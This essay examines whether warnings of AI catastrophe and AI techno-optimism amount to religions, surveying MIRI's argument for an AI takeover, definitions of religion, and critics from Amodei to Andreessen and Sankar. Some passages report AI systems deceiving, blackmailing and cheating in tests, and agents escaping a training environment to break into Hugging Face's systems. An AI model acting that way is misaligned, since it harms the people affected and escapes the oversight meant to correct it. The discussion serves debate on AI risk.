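# Religious framing in debates about AI doom and AI optimism

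## What the dispute is about and what "religious" can mean

Two opposed forecasts dominate public argument about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI). One is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would probably kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. The other is that AI will bring abundance, cure diseases and speed up science, and that slowing it down is the greater danger. Critics have called both views religious, pointing to talk of an approaching end or a coming paradise and to the close-knit communities where such talk circulates. The people they describe this way usually reply that they have made an argument about a technology, and that calling it a religion does not answer the argument.

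### The two camps

A *doomer* is someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. The label is usually a criticism, though some accept it. A *techno-optimist* expects faster technological progress, including in AI, to bring large benefits, and opposes slowing it. People in and around the AI industry often state their position as a p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

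The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded the rationalist movement, a subculture devoted to clearer thinking, has put the odds at 99.5%. Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a figure above 95% in an interview for Sigal Samuel's essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The same document quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, at 10% within 20 years and, on another occasion, at more than 50%, and Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, at somewhere between 10% and 90%. These numbers do not all measure the same thing, since MIRI's assumes that governments do little and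 Hinton's lower one has a time limit.

Many people fall between the camps or outside them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, denies that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but treats it as a real risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he judges that "our odds are good" if people act decisively. Samuel describes a "normalist" camp that sees AI as a large change, like electricity or the internet, to which society can adapt with safety research and sensible rules. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a comparison of three outlooks on AI, the Distributed AI Research Institute rejects the choice between seeing AI as a threat and seeing it as a saviour.

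Doomers and techno-optimists have more in common than the labels suggest. Yudkowsky originally wanted to hasten superintelligence, and he told Samuel that it is humanity's only hope of settling other galaxies. He and the more ambitious optimists agree that AI could remake the world. Normalists doubt this, so it is harder to accuse them of awaiting an apocalypse or a paradise.

The basic case for catastrophe, as MIRI presents it, has four steps. First, AI can surpass human ability, because computer hardware is faster than neurons and developers can keep adding more of it. Second, companies want AI that can finish long and difficult tasks, and a system that does this must keep pursuing an outcome despite obstacles. Third, developers train a system rather than writing its goals into it, so it will probably pursue something they did not intend. Natural selection similarly favoured reproduction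 but produced humans with a taste for junk food. Fourth, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and control and no risk of shutdown. Humans use resources and could interfere, so a much more capable system with the wrong goal would remove them, even if it did not hate them.

Part of this case depends on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis, defines intelligence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. On this view, a superb planner could care only about the number of paperclips in the universe. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold very complex goals, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

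The orthogonality thesis undermines the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself that killing people is wrong. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if objective moral facts exist, because a system might plan brilliantly and still lack the ability to grasp them. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how likely any actual AI is to have bad goals. Bostrom pairs it with a second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as survival and resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats orthogonality as one of two further premises needed to argue from power-seeking to catastrophe.

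Critics have attacked both theses. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom had already granted that an intelligent alien that evolved would probably care about food, injury and offspring, but he argued that an artificial mind need not. The objection therefore works only if training an AI resembles evolution in the relevant respect, and even then the resulting values might not favour humans. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that none of the leading defences of the other thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the argument. Amodei objects, from experience of building AI systems, that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from and do not pursue one narrow goal with perfect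 consistency.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the basic case for optimism in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argues that human intelligence is behind nearly every improvement in living standards, from medicine to law, and that AI adds to that intelligence. Every child could have a tireless tutor and every scientist a capable assistant, and faster productivity growth would raise wages and create new industries. Andreessen says that people build, own and control AI. He considers the fear that it will decide to kill them a category error, because animals evolved to fight for survival, whereas a program is not alive and has no goals. He adds that technologies from electric lighting to the internet have set off moral panics, and he asks doomers what observation would prove them wrong. Because he expects such large benefits, he regards developing AI as a moral obligation.

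The weakest premise here is that AI has no goals. MIRI uses "goal" to mean a pattern of behaviour, and by that standard the chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning, though nobody thinks it is alive. Singal recounts in *Will AI Kill You?* that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents, single-mindedly pursuing an assigned task, got out of a training environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. That falls far short of a plan to kill anyone, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that software only does what its owners want. In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objected that its list of what intelligence has achieved leaves out weapons. Amodei's optimism avoids both problems. He expects great advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, on condition that people deal with the risks first.

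### Defining religion

Neither case includes a god, so whether either counts as religious depends on the definition of "religious", which scholars have never settled. Kevin Schilbrack's survey *The Concept of Religion* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) distinguishes definitions by content, definitions by function, and approaches that look for no single defining feature.

A definition by content requires belief in a particular kind of reality. The anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed the best-known one in 1871, defining religion as "belief in spiritual beings". Two centuries earlier, Edward Herbert had also required a supreme deity and rewards or punishments after death, which comes close to the everyday idea of salvation. Later scholars set broader definitions. Clifford Geertz accepted any conception of a general order of existence, so belief in impersonal principles such as karma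 or the Dao would qualify. Belief in a coming end of the world is typical religious content, but it isn't enough to make a view religious under any of these definitions.

A functional definition identifies religion by what it does for people rather than by what they believe. For the sociologist Émile Durkheim, religion was any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community. For the theologian Paul Tillich, it was whatever dominant concern organises a person's values. Neither definition requires gods, so scholars have classed nationalism, capitalism, Marxism and celebrity fandom as religions. Schilbrack warns that anyone who defines religion as whatever gives people cohesion or orientation will find it everywhere, and that this is "not a discovery but a product of one's definition".

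The third approach borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. Harrison's *The Pragmatics of Defining Religion in a Multi-cultural World* (2006) applies the idea to religions. Christians share reverence for a founder with Theravada Buddhists, who do not believe in a God, and belief in a God with Shaivite Hindus, who do not revere a founder. Harrison prefers this approach because the alternatives tend to be either too broad, admitting Marxism, or too narrow, excluding Theravada Buddhism. She concedes that almost anything resembles a religion in some respect, and that any rule about which resemblances matter brings back the assumptions the approach was meant to avoid. She responds by accepting borderline cases, as people do with the word "bald".

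Schilbrack describes a stricter version that uses a count. His sample list has five features:

- belief in superempirical beings or powers
- ethical norms
- worship rituals
- participation that believers expect to benefit them
- a sense of being a distinct community

A way of life with four of the features is clearly a religion, and one with three is a borderline case. One with only two is not a religion, but might count as a "quasi-religion". "Superempirical" is Schilbrack's own term for things that are not empirical and were not produced by anything empirical.

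Suppose an engineer quits her job to campaign against superintelligence because she expects it to kill everyone, and her closest friends are fellow campaigners. A second person accepts the same forecast after reading a book but changes nothing in his life. The table applies the definitions to both people, and to nationalism for comparison.

| Case | Content (Tylor) | Function (Durkheim, Tillich) | Family resemblance (five features) |
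|---|---|---|---|
| The campaigner | No: a superintelligence would be a machine | Yes: the cause orders her values and binds her group | Quasi-religion: norms and community |
| The reader | No | No | No |
| Nationalism | No | Yes | Borderline, or clear if flag ceremonies count as worship |

The engineer and the reader believe the same thing, but under the functional definition the belief counts as religion for only one of them. Nationalism meets the looser tests at least as well as the campaigner does. Schilbrack notes that a scholar can exclude nationalism by requiring superempirical belief, but the same rule would exclude the campaigner.

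The philosopher William Alston proposed a longer list of nine features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Concept of Religion* sets out in full. The campaigner has perhaps four of them: a moral code, a world view, a life organised around that view, and a group that shares it. She lacks supernatural beings, sacred objects, ritual and prayer, and whether her dread is a religious feeling is debatable. Alston never specified how many features a religion must have. He also thought the strength of each feature mattered, so three strong ones might outweigh four weak ones.

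### Description, explanation and debunking

People who call a view of AI religious may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The mildest use of "religious" is to describe the view, or the group that holds it, as resembling a religion. Amodei's complaint that some people think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way is largely a description of this sort. Texts, interviews and fieldwork can support such a description if the person making it defines religion and compares the group with others. The comparison matters because every human institution has shared beliefs, values and activities, as Schilbrack's encyclopedia entry points out, citing the anthropologist Melford Spiro. Listing such features in a doomer group shows little unless a trade union or a climate campaign would have fewer of them. Samuel's description is more cautious. She found it difficult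 to hold the doomer and normalist stories in mind together, and concluded that both were worldviews, in which assumptions, evidence and values reinforce one another, so her description applies to normalists as much as to doomers.

An explanation goes further and attributes belief in the forecast to religious needs or inherited religious ideas. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, for example, that computing culture recycles religious themes because humans evolved those patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. Likeness to religion alone cannot establish a religious cause. The relevant evidence is how individuals came to the belief, whether fear of death or a religious upbringing predicts it, and whether historians can trace an idea from a church to a research institute.

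Anyone claiming that doomerism descends from religion also has to rule out rival explanations. *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (2026), by the philosopher Eric Schliesser, describes apocalyptic expectations (those of an imminent, total break in history) and related fears of cosmic catastrophe that grew out of the science of their day. The ancient Stoics' astronomy led them to expect repeated ends of worlds, and in the eighteenth century people worried that the solar system might be unstable. Mathematicians worked on the latter problem and found more stability than they had feared. Schliesser still thinks that many elements of present-day doomerism plainly come from Christianity, but his examples show that this has to be demonstrated for each element.

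The strongest claim is a debunking one, that the view is religious and therefore probably false or at least unjustified. Supporting it would require showing that the causes of the belief are unrelated to its truth and that no good independent argument remains. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker who attempted this by arguing that doomers make up mechanisms without evidence, that this error resembles religious belief, and that doom talk therefore resembles a new religion. If the mechanisms lack evidence, that is reason enough to doubt them, and the comparison with religion adds nothing. Singal objects to a related shortcut, dismissing warnings about AI because many of the people who give them live unusual lives in Berkeley.

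### Metaphor and literal belief

Both camps use religious vocabulary, and much of it is decorative. MIRI illustrates one training problem with a disobedient summoned demon, and calls the image a literary trope. Andreessen introduces his essay as "good news". A rough test is to replace the religious word with a plain one and see whether the belief changes. Replacing MIRI's demon with a system whose goals differ from the ones its developers tried to instil leaves the argument unchanged.

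Other cases fail that test. Epstein describes Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Without the worship, nothing distinctive about it is left. Levandowski closed the church in 2021, gave its remaining funds of about $172,000 to a civil rights organisation, and announced a revival in 2023 with what he called a couple of thousand people. Even this church does not clearly meet a strict definition of religion by content. Levandowski said he meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not a god who makes lightning, and an object that engineers build in a data centre is not superempirical in Schilbrack's sense.

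Roko's Basilisk is harder to classify. It began as a post on LessWrong, the rationalists' online forum, about a future superintelligence that would torture everyone who had not helped create it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said that the discussion had psychologically damaged some readers, but a thought experiment can upset people without becoming a religious belief. Epstein calls the idea AI hell and considers it more influential than Way of the Future, but he names nobody who worships the machine and admits that many who entertain such scenarios may not be serious.

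Epstein's clearest example of religion in the literal sense is Lincoln Cannon, a leading theologian of Mormon Transhumanism. Cannon told Epstein that he considers the Christian resurrection of the dead and the technological "singularity", the expected moment when machine intelligence transforms the world, to be "the same thing". Cannon already believes in God, and contrasted himself with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who he said "would say God doesn't exist . . . yet".

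## The charge against people who warn of AI catastrophe

People who call the fear of AI a religion are usually objecting to how doomers talk, how certain they sound, what they demand, how they behave as a group, or how little evidence they offer. Few mean that doomers worship anything. A critic can be right about one of these objections and wrong about the rest, so it matters which of them each critic is making.

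### Amodei's warning about doomerism

Dario Amodei's version of the charge is harder for doomers to dismiss because he takes the risk seriously himself. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he tells people who discuss AI risk to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers both false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly for thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

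Amodei doesn't define "quasi-religious", but his account of recent history shows what he means. Worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, and he thinks some of the least sensible people then got the most attention, often through sensational social media accounts. They used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He believes this made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a partisan issue. By 2025 and 2026, he writes, AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. He objects to the doomers' certainty, language and unsupported demands but, unlike other critics, does not accuse them of forming a cult.

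In a footnote, Amodei extends the complaint to optimists. His earlier essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, had warned against treating those benefits as a prophecy of salvation. He now adds that prophecies of salvation and doom are both unhelpful for confronting the real world, "for basically the same reasons". According to the UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, he presents himself as the adult in the room, between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists.

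Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects that symmetry in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls it "asymmetric bothsidesism" because he thinks the people who want to speed AI up are far more sensational and far better funded. He cites Andreessen calling AI the "Philosopher's Stone" as an example. Mowshowitz considers "quasi-religious" an ad hominem attack that lowers the standing of anyone more worried than Amodei and distances Amodei from similar attacks. He answers the complaint that such warnings sound like science fiction by saying that any accurate description of a world with very powerful AI would.

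Mowshowitz accepts part of the complaint about demands. He considers the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, a mistake, and he thinks several proposed laws covered models that were too small. He adds that every important cause has overreached at some point. He and Amodei also disagree about the backlash, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. Resolving that disagreement would require evidence about why politicians changed their minds.

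Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, objects that Amodei never says whom he is criticising, so nobody can answer. He said this in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, who published it as *What Dario Amodei Misses in "The Adolescence of Technology"*. Shapira thinks the vagueness lets Amodei use the weakest doomers to discredit the strongest. He accepts that some people who expect doom are religious, such as those who think AI is the Antichrist, but says that the people around MIRI are among the least religious. That defence doesn't answer the charge, because "quasi-religious" is a term people use against non-believers, and an atheist can meet a functional definition of religion as easily as anyone else.

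Stewart is more convincing about inevitability. He told Shapira that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would relax and do nothing. He puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 60–90%, and the chance of disaster if someone built it with current techniques at more than 90%. Most of his optimism comes from the possibility that nobody will build it. The near-certainty applies only if someone does, as in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei is right that some doomers hold this conditional claim with great confidence, but he is wrong to treat it as fatalism, since people who believe it have a reason to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

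Mowshowitz also recommends a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who distinguishes the view that the risk is very high from unreasonable, sensational people who hold it. Amodei's definition conflates the two, but discrediting the people does not refute the view. Greenblatt, who puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, points out that Amodei would not want to be held responsible for every sensational person who thinks the risk is low.

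### Amodei's argument about evidence

Amodei also objects, on non-religious grounds, to the argument that training will teach AI to seek power everywhere. Many doomers expect this because power helps with most of the tasks that developers train AI on. Amodei replies that people have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. His main example is the assumption that an AI has a single, narrow goal, which he thinks real models are too messy to fit.

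Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers that a superintelligence with a hundred different goals would behave just as dangerously as one that wanted only paperclips. Writers use the single goal because it is easier to explain. This addresses Amodei's point about the number of goals, but not his point that current models don't pursue their goals single-mindedly. Mowshowitz expects this messiness to disappear as systems become more capable, as he thinks it does in people who master a field. Amodei grants that AI systems become more coherent over long tasks as they improve, which gives that prediction some support, but experience with today's models cannot settle it.

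The two sides don't agree on what the argument is. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they want to engage with people who think their work will destroy the world, but that there is no standard argument to respond to and no text that unifies the AI safety community. This is the reverse of Stewart's complaint. Their objection was stronger before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, though doomers outside MIRI are not bound by what the book says.

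Amodei still considers the risk serious. He reports that AI models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating, and that such behaviour has appeared in Anthropic's own tests. He argues that some strange behaviours will be persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. In his view, this is "a recipe for existential danger" even without a detailed story about power-seeking. He calls the situation a "serious civilizational challenge", and says a competent official might describe it to a head of state as the worst national security threat in a century.

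The substantive disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Amodei wants limited rules now, and would support much stronger ones only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Stewart, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, says this reverses the burden of proof, because a company ought to show that its project will not destroy the world. He also thinks Amodei defines empirical evidence so narrowly that the only option left is to keep going and see what happens. Greenblatt objects that evidence from current models may be a poor guide to far more capable systems. These objections are serious, as is Amodei's point that theories about AI have a poor record, and none of these arguments depends on whether doomers resemble a religious group.

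A test based on language would class Amodei's essay as religious. He opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, and closes by saying that survival depends on "our spirit and our soul". A test based on content would class it the same way, because he thinks AI could surpass people at essentially everything within a few years and sees a hugely better world if humanity gets through. He differs from MIRI in being less confident of disaster and asking for less, and he can state both differences without mentioning religion.

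Their proposals have since moved closer together. In January, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". In September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, he published another essay urging AI companies to pace their development and not let competition push capabilities ahead of alignment and monitoring. By then, critics were describing Anthropic itself in religious terms.

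### Cultists, Baptists and bootleggers

The label was already common in the spring of 2023. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and media writer, collected early examples in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. One came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who said that doomism was "quickly becoming indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion", with prophecies about an omnipotent entity that doesn't exist. LeCun objects to the content of the belief, but doomers agree that the entity doesn't exist and are asking people not to build it.

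Weiss-Blatt offered criteria for spotting a doomer, including making up scenarios, having no evidence for them, watching or reading too much science fiction, and claiming that only a chosen few can stop AI's godlike power. She concluded that Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris met every criterion, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who worried about misinformation, did not. But because one of the criteria is having no evidence, anyone who uses the list to classify Yudkowsky must first decide that his argument fails.

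Andreessen made the fullest version of the charge that June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a distinction that economists draw from American Prohibition in the 1920s. Baptists supported Prohibition because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. In the AI debate, he wrote, the Baptists are true believers in catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from startups and open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms meant to shrink them left them larger.

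Andreessen then blurred the distinction between Baptists and bootleggers by arguing that salaried AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that many apparent Baptists are therefore bootleggers too. Jacobs followed a link that Andreessen gave as an example and found researchers already employed at Stanford who had started a project on both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and had reported many benefits. In his marginal notes, he called Andreessen's description of them a lie. The argument about salaries also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in the startups that regulation might hold back.

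Others have since turned the money argument on particular targets. In 2025, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025). In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the radio host Erick Erickson argues that Anthropic needs money for computing, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and wants Washington to freeze its competitors in place before open-source models catch up. The science writer Philip Ball also blames the industry, but for the opposite political reason. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says that technology companies built up a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and now seem to believe it themselves.

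It is hard to accuse the same person of both religious belief and greed, because a cult member believes his own warnings, while a profiteer only needs other people to believe them. Andreessen's analogy of Baptists and bootleggers allows a movement to contain both sincere believers and profiteers, but a critic who uses either explanation has to say which people it covers and why. People who left well-paid laboratory jobs to give warnings look more like the Baptists.

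After arguing that software cannot want to kill anyone, Andreessen says that AI risk has become a cult, with "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs". He places it among the thousands of cults that California has produced, from harmless ones to the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family. He links to a few personal accounts, one of them by someone who had spent time around MIRI, but describes none of the behaviour himself. Instead, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the expectation that a total break in history will lead to a perfected age, and inserts AI into it.

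| Part of the definition | What Andreessen inserts | Fit with the case for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A coming transformation will change everything | The arrival of AI, then utopia, dystopia or the end of the world | Good, but many optimists expect this too |
| Only dramatic events can change the world | AI bans, airstrikes on data centres, nuclear strikes | Partial: doomers want drastic measures in order to prevent a change |
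| A devout group will bring about the change or survive it | Nothing | Poor: extinction would kill the believers as well |
| A purified world will follow and reward the believers | AI bans, and recognition that the believers were right | Poor: a ban would mostly preserve the present world |

The definition best fits Yudkowsky's hope that a safe superintelligence would one day let humanity settle other galaxies, which does resemble a perfected age. Andreessen could have made a better case from this hope, but in his own essay he looks forward to interstellar travel and the end of all disease, so the resemblance doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky's views from his.

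Andreessen's complaint about extreme demands has more substance. Yudkowsky had argued in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also said that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. Andreessen described this as a call for physical violence, and it does propose that states use force. Whether the proposal is reasonable depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If the probability is tiny, the proposal is reckless, but if it is 90%, many people with no interest in cults would consider it. Governments already threaten force to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. An extreme demand therefore doesn't show that the forecast behind it is irrational.

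Jacobs complains that shouting "you're in a cult" doesn't answer the question of whether AI will kill everyone. His criticism carries more weight because he sees no plausible way that AI could. He goes too far in saying that Andreessen never addresses the question, since Andreessen tries to answer it by claiming that software has no goals. But the pages about cults don't make that claim any stronger.

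### Sankar's "doomsday cult"

The argument became a national political fight in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball recounts that Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The Free Press Journal reported that two researchers then announced they had left Google DeepMind with related worries, and that Trump called the whole thing a hoax.

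The administration's allies blamed *effective altruism*, a movement that began in the 2000s as an attempt to make charitable giving more cost-effective. Many of its followers now consider preventing an AI catastrophe the most urgent way to do good. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", which The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* credits with starting the feud.

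Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, made the charge in religious terms. "This is really a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult," he told Fox News, in remarks quoted by the conservative website Townhall (2026). He said that effective altruism is the dominant culture of Silicon Valley's AI laboratories, and that it has prophesied the end of humanity since the early 2000s, "before AI was a thing", with no basis in technical reality. In an essay for *The Free Press*, according to The Free Press Journal, he added that the movement is trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He compared it to Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who promised to spend his cryptocurrency fortune on protecting humanity and went to prison for stealing billions of dollars from customers.

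Sankar's chronology is muddled. AI research dates from the 1950s, and effective altruism started with charity and took up the fear of AI later. But he is right that the fear is older than today's systems. Amodei says the argument about power-seeking goes back at least 20 years. Doomers therefore did not originally get their view from experiments on language models, which gives some reason to suspect that they interpret new results to suit it. But a warning is only useful if it comes before the danger, so the better test of their view is whether later events fit it.

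An editorial from *The Economist*, published in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, notes that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that effective altruists described on their blogs years ago. On September 28th, 2026, twelve days after Fox News posted Sankar's remarks, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model because it had appeared too dangerous in testing. These events make it hard to maintain that the worry about AI catastrophe has no technical basis, though they don't show that AI will kill everyone.

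Townhall adds that most people who demand panic cannot clearly explain what the technology can do. That doesn't describe Hubinger or the researchers from DeepMind, and Sankar himself complains that a religious ideology has taken over "the minds of our researchers". He would have a better argument if he focused on who goes to work in the laboratories. According to the same editorial, effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed people who understood the dangers should control the technology. If many employees feared AI before they were hired, their alarm is weaker evidence than it looks. Coxon fits this pattern, since Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* traces his formative years to the rationalist subculture in London. Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", is an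 exception because he made his name in AI research long before effective altruism existed.

The editorial accuses the critics of attacking "the nerd" instead of the argument, and finds the word "cultish" too crude, though it also thinks that effective altruists reach some odd conclusions. Talking Points Memo is harsher about the movement, calling the popular forms of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (a related philosophy concerned with the far future) a mix of the absurd and the nonsensical. It admits that the number of doomers who come from that world gives it pause, but similarly warns that the absurdity of those ideas does not show that AI is fine.

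### The Antichrist and the evil god

For a few critics, the charge is literally theological. In September and October 2025, the investor and Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. Recordings soon reached the press. Thiel argued that a modern Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe, including from AI, and offering safety in return for control. He named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

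Unlike Andreessen, Thiel is less concerned with whether doomers are irrational than with what others could do with the fear they spread. He frames the danger in terms of the Antichrist, but people of any religion or none can share the political worry that a body strong enough to stop AI everywhere could become a tyranny. Doomers who want a worldwide ban need an answer to that worry. But it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since a tyrant could exploit a real threat as easily as an imaginary one. The New Republic also lists Thiel among the wealthy men who have publicly embraced and funded parts of effective altruism, which complicates his charge.

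A column in The Blaze (2026), a conservative outlet, accuses doomers of bad theology. It calls their view "The Evil God Delusion" and argues that Christians should reject it because no evil god exists or can exist, even if people try to build one. The argument assumes that a superintelligence would be a god. The column acknowledges that some doomers expect AI to destroy humanity by accident, out of indifference, but dismisses the difference by claiming that modern people can't tell misfortune from evil. MIRI's argument, though, is about a machine with the wrong goals and enough ability to achieve them, and a Christian could question whether such a machine would be safe without believing it would be divine.

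Sankar also offered a psychological explanation in a 2025 interview, quoted in The Blaze's *'Don't be evil' may be dead, but 'don't be Frankenstein' is alive* (2026). He said that secular people in Silicon Valley were filling "the God-shaped hole in their heart" with artificial general intelligence, and that religious people were the most sceptical. He added that for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, "it becomes what they wish were true". This explanation suits the optimists better than the doomers, because a wish might explain why somebody expects AI to bring paradise, but it is much less obvious why anybody would wish for extinction.

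Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford who had dealt with AI in the House of Lords, argued that people should not dismiss theories of extinction by AI as modern apocalyptic myths, even where the language echoes religious prophecy. He was speaking in a debate on AI and the future of humanity, which The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) describes. His examples were mostly effects that AI already has on warfare, healthcare and education. These are good reasons for politicians to pay attention to AI, but they don't show that it is likely to kill everyone.

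## The counter-charge against techno-optimists

Critics who call techno-optimism a religion can quote plenty of religious language from its supporters. Marc Andreessen inserted AI risk into a definition of millenarianism in June 2023, then in October published a statement of his own beliefs that named enemies and patron saints. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has accepted that his movement and Christianity use equivalent metaphors, and Elon Musk has named a year by which he says money will no longer matter. Religious leaders and believers have also joined the argument, on both sides.

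### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on economic growth and that technology is its only lasting source. He reasons that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He thinks that free markets are the best way to produce new technology, and that AI matters because intelligence and energy together can make everything else cheap.

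Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" has about 5,200 words, and Fortune (2023) counted the phrase "We believe" 113 times. The Nicene Creed, which many Christians recite in church, begins with the same two words. An article on the Genetic Literacy Project's website called the essay "more a religious catechism" than a manifesto. Andreessen also says he brings "the good news", refers to "fallen humanity", and ends with a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". The saints include Adam Smith, the computing pioneer Ada Lovelace, several anonymous social media accounts and John Galt, a character in a novel. Max Olson, a sympathetic reader who shared the essay from Andreessen's Substack page, asked whether the ideology was "slowly moving toward religion status".

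Andreessen had a secular model too. He paraphrases, without naming it, the *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, in which the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti glorified speed, machines and war, and he includes Marinetti among the saints. A commentary in Fortune (2023) the next day called the essay "a political-economic tract" defending infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. That description fits more of the text than a religious one does, since most of the 113 beliefs are about markets, prices, energy or character. Of Schilbrack's five features, the essay has ethical norms, an invitation to join a community and arguably a promise to benefit those who join, but no worship and nothing superempirical. Having two or three of the features makes it a quasi-religion or a borderline case, which is roughly the same result as for the campaigner against superintelligence.

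Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He lists "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the Precautionary Principle, the rule that a technology should be held back until there is good reason to think it safe. He blames these ideas on six decades of "mass demoralization", and says the people who hold them suffer from resentment and need help to escape. This is the most cult-like part of the essay, because it explains away disagreement without answering it. Sankar later explained away secular engineers' views in the same way, with his "God-shaped hole". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* objects that Andreessen is attacking a straw man, since most critics like technology and want a say in how companies use it.

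Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so if AI is slowed, some people will die who could have lived. He calls letting this happen "a form of murder". His premises are plausible, because people die when an effective treatment is delayed. But murder normally requires an intention to kill, and by Andreessen's standard an investor who funded a video game instead of a vaccine would be guilty of it.

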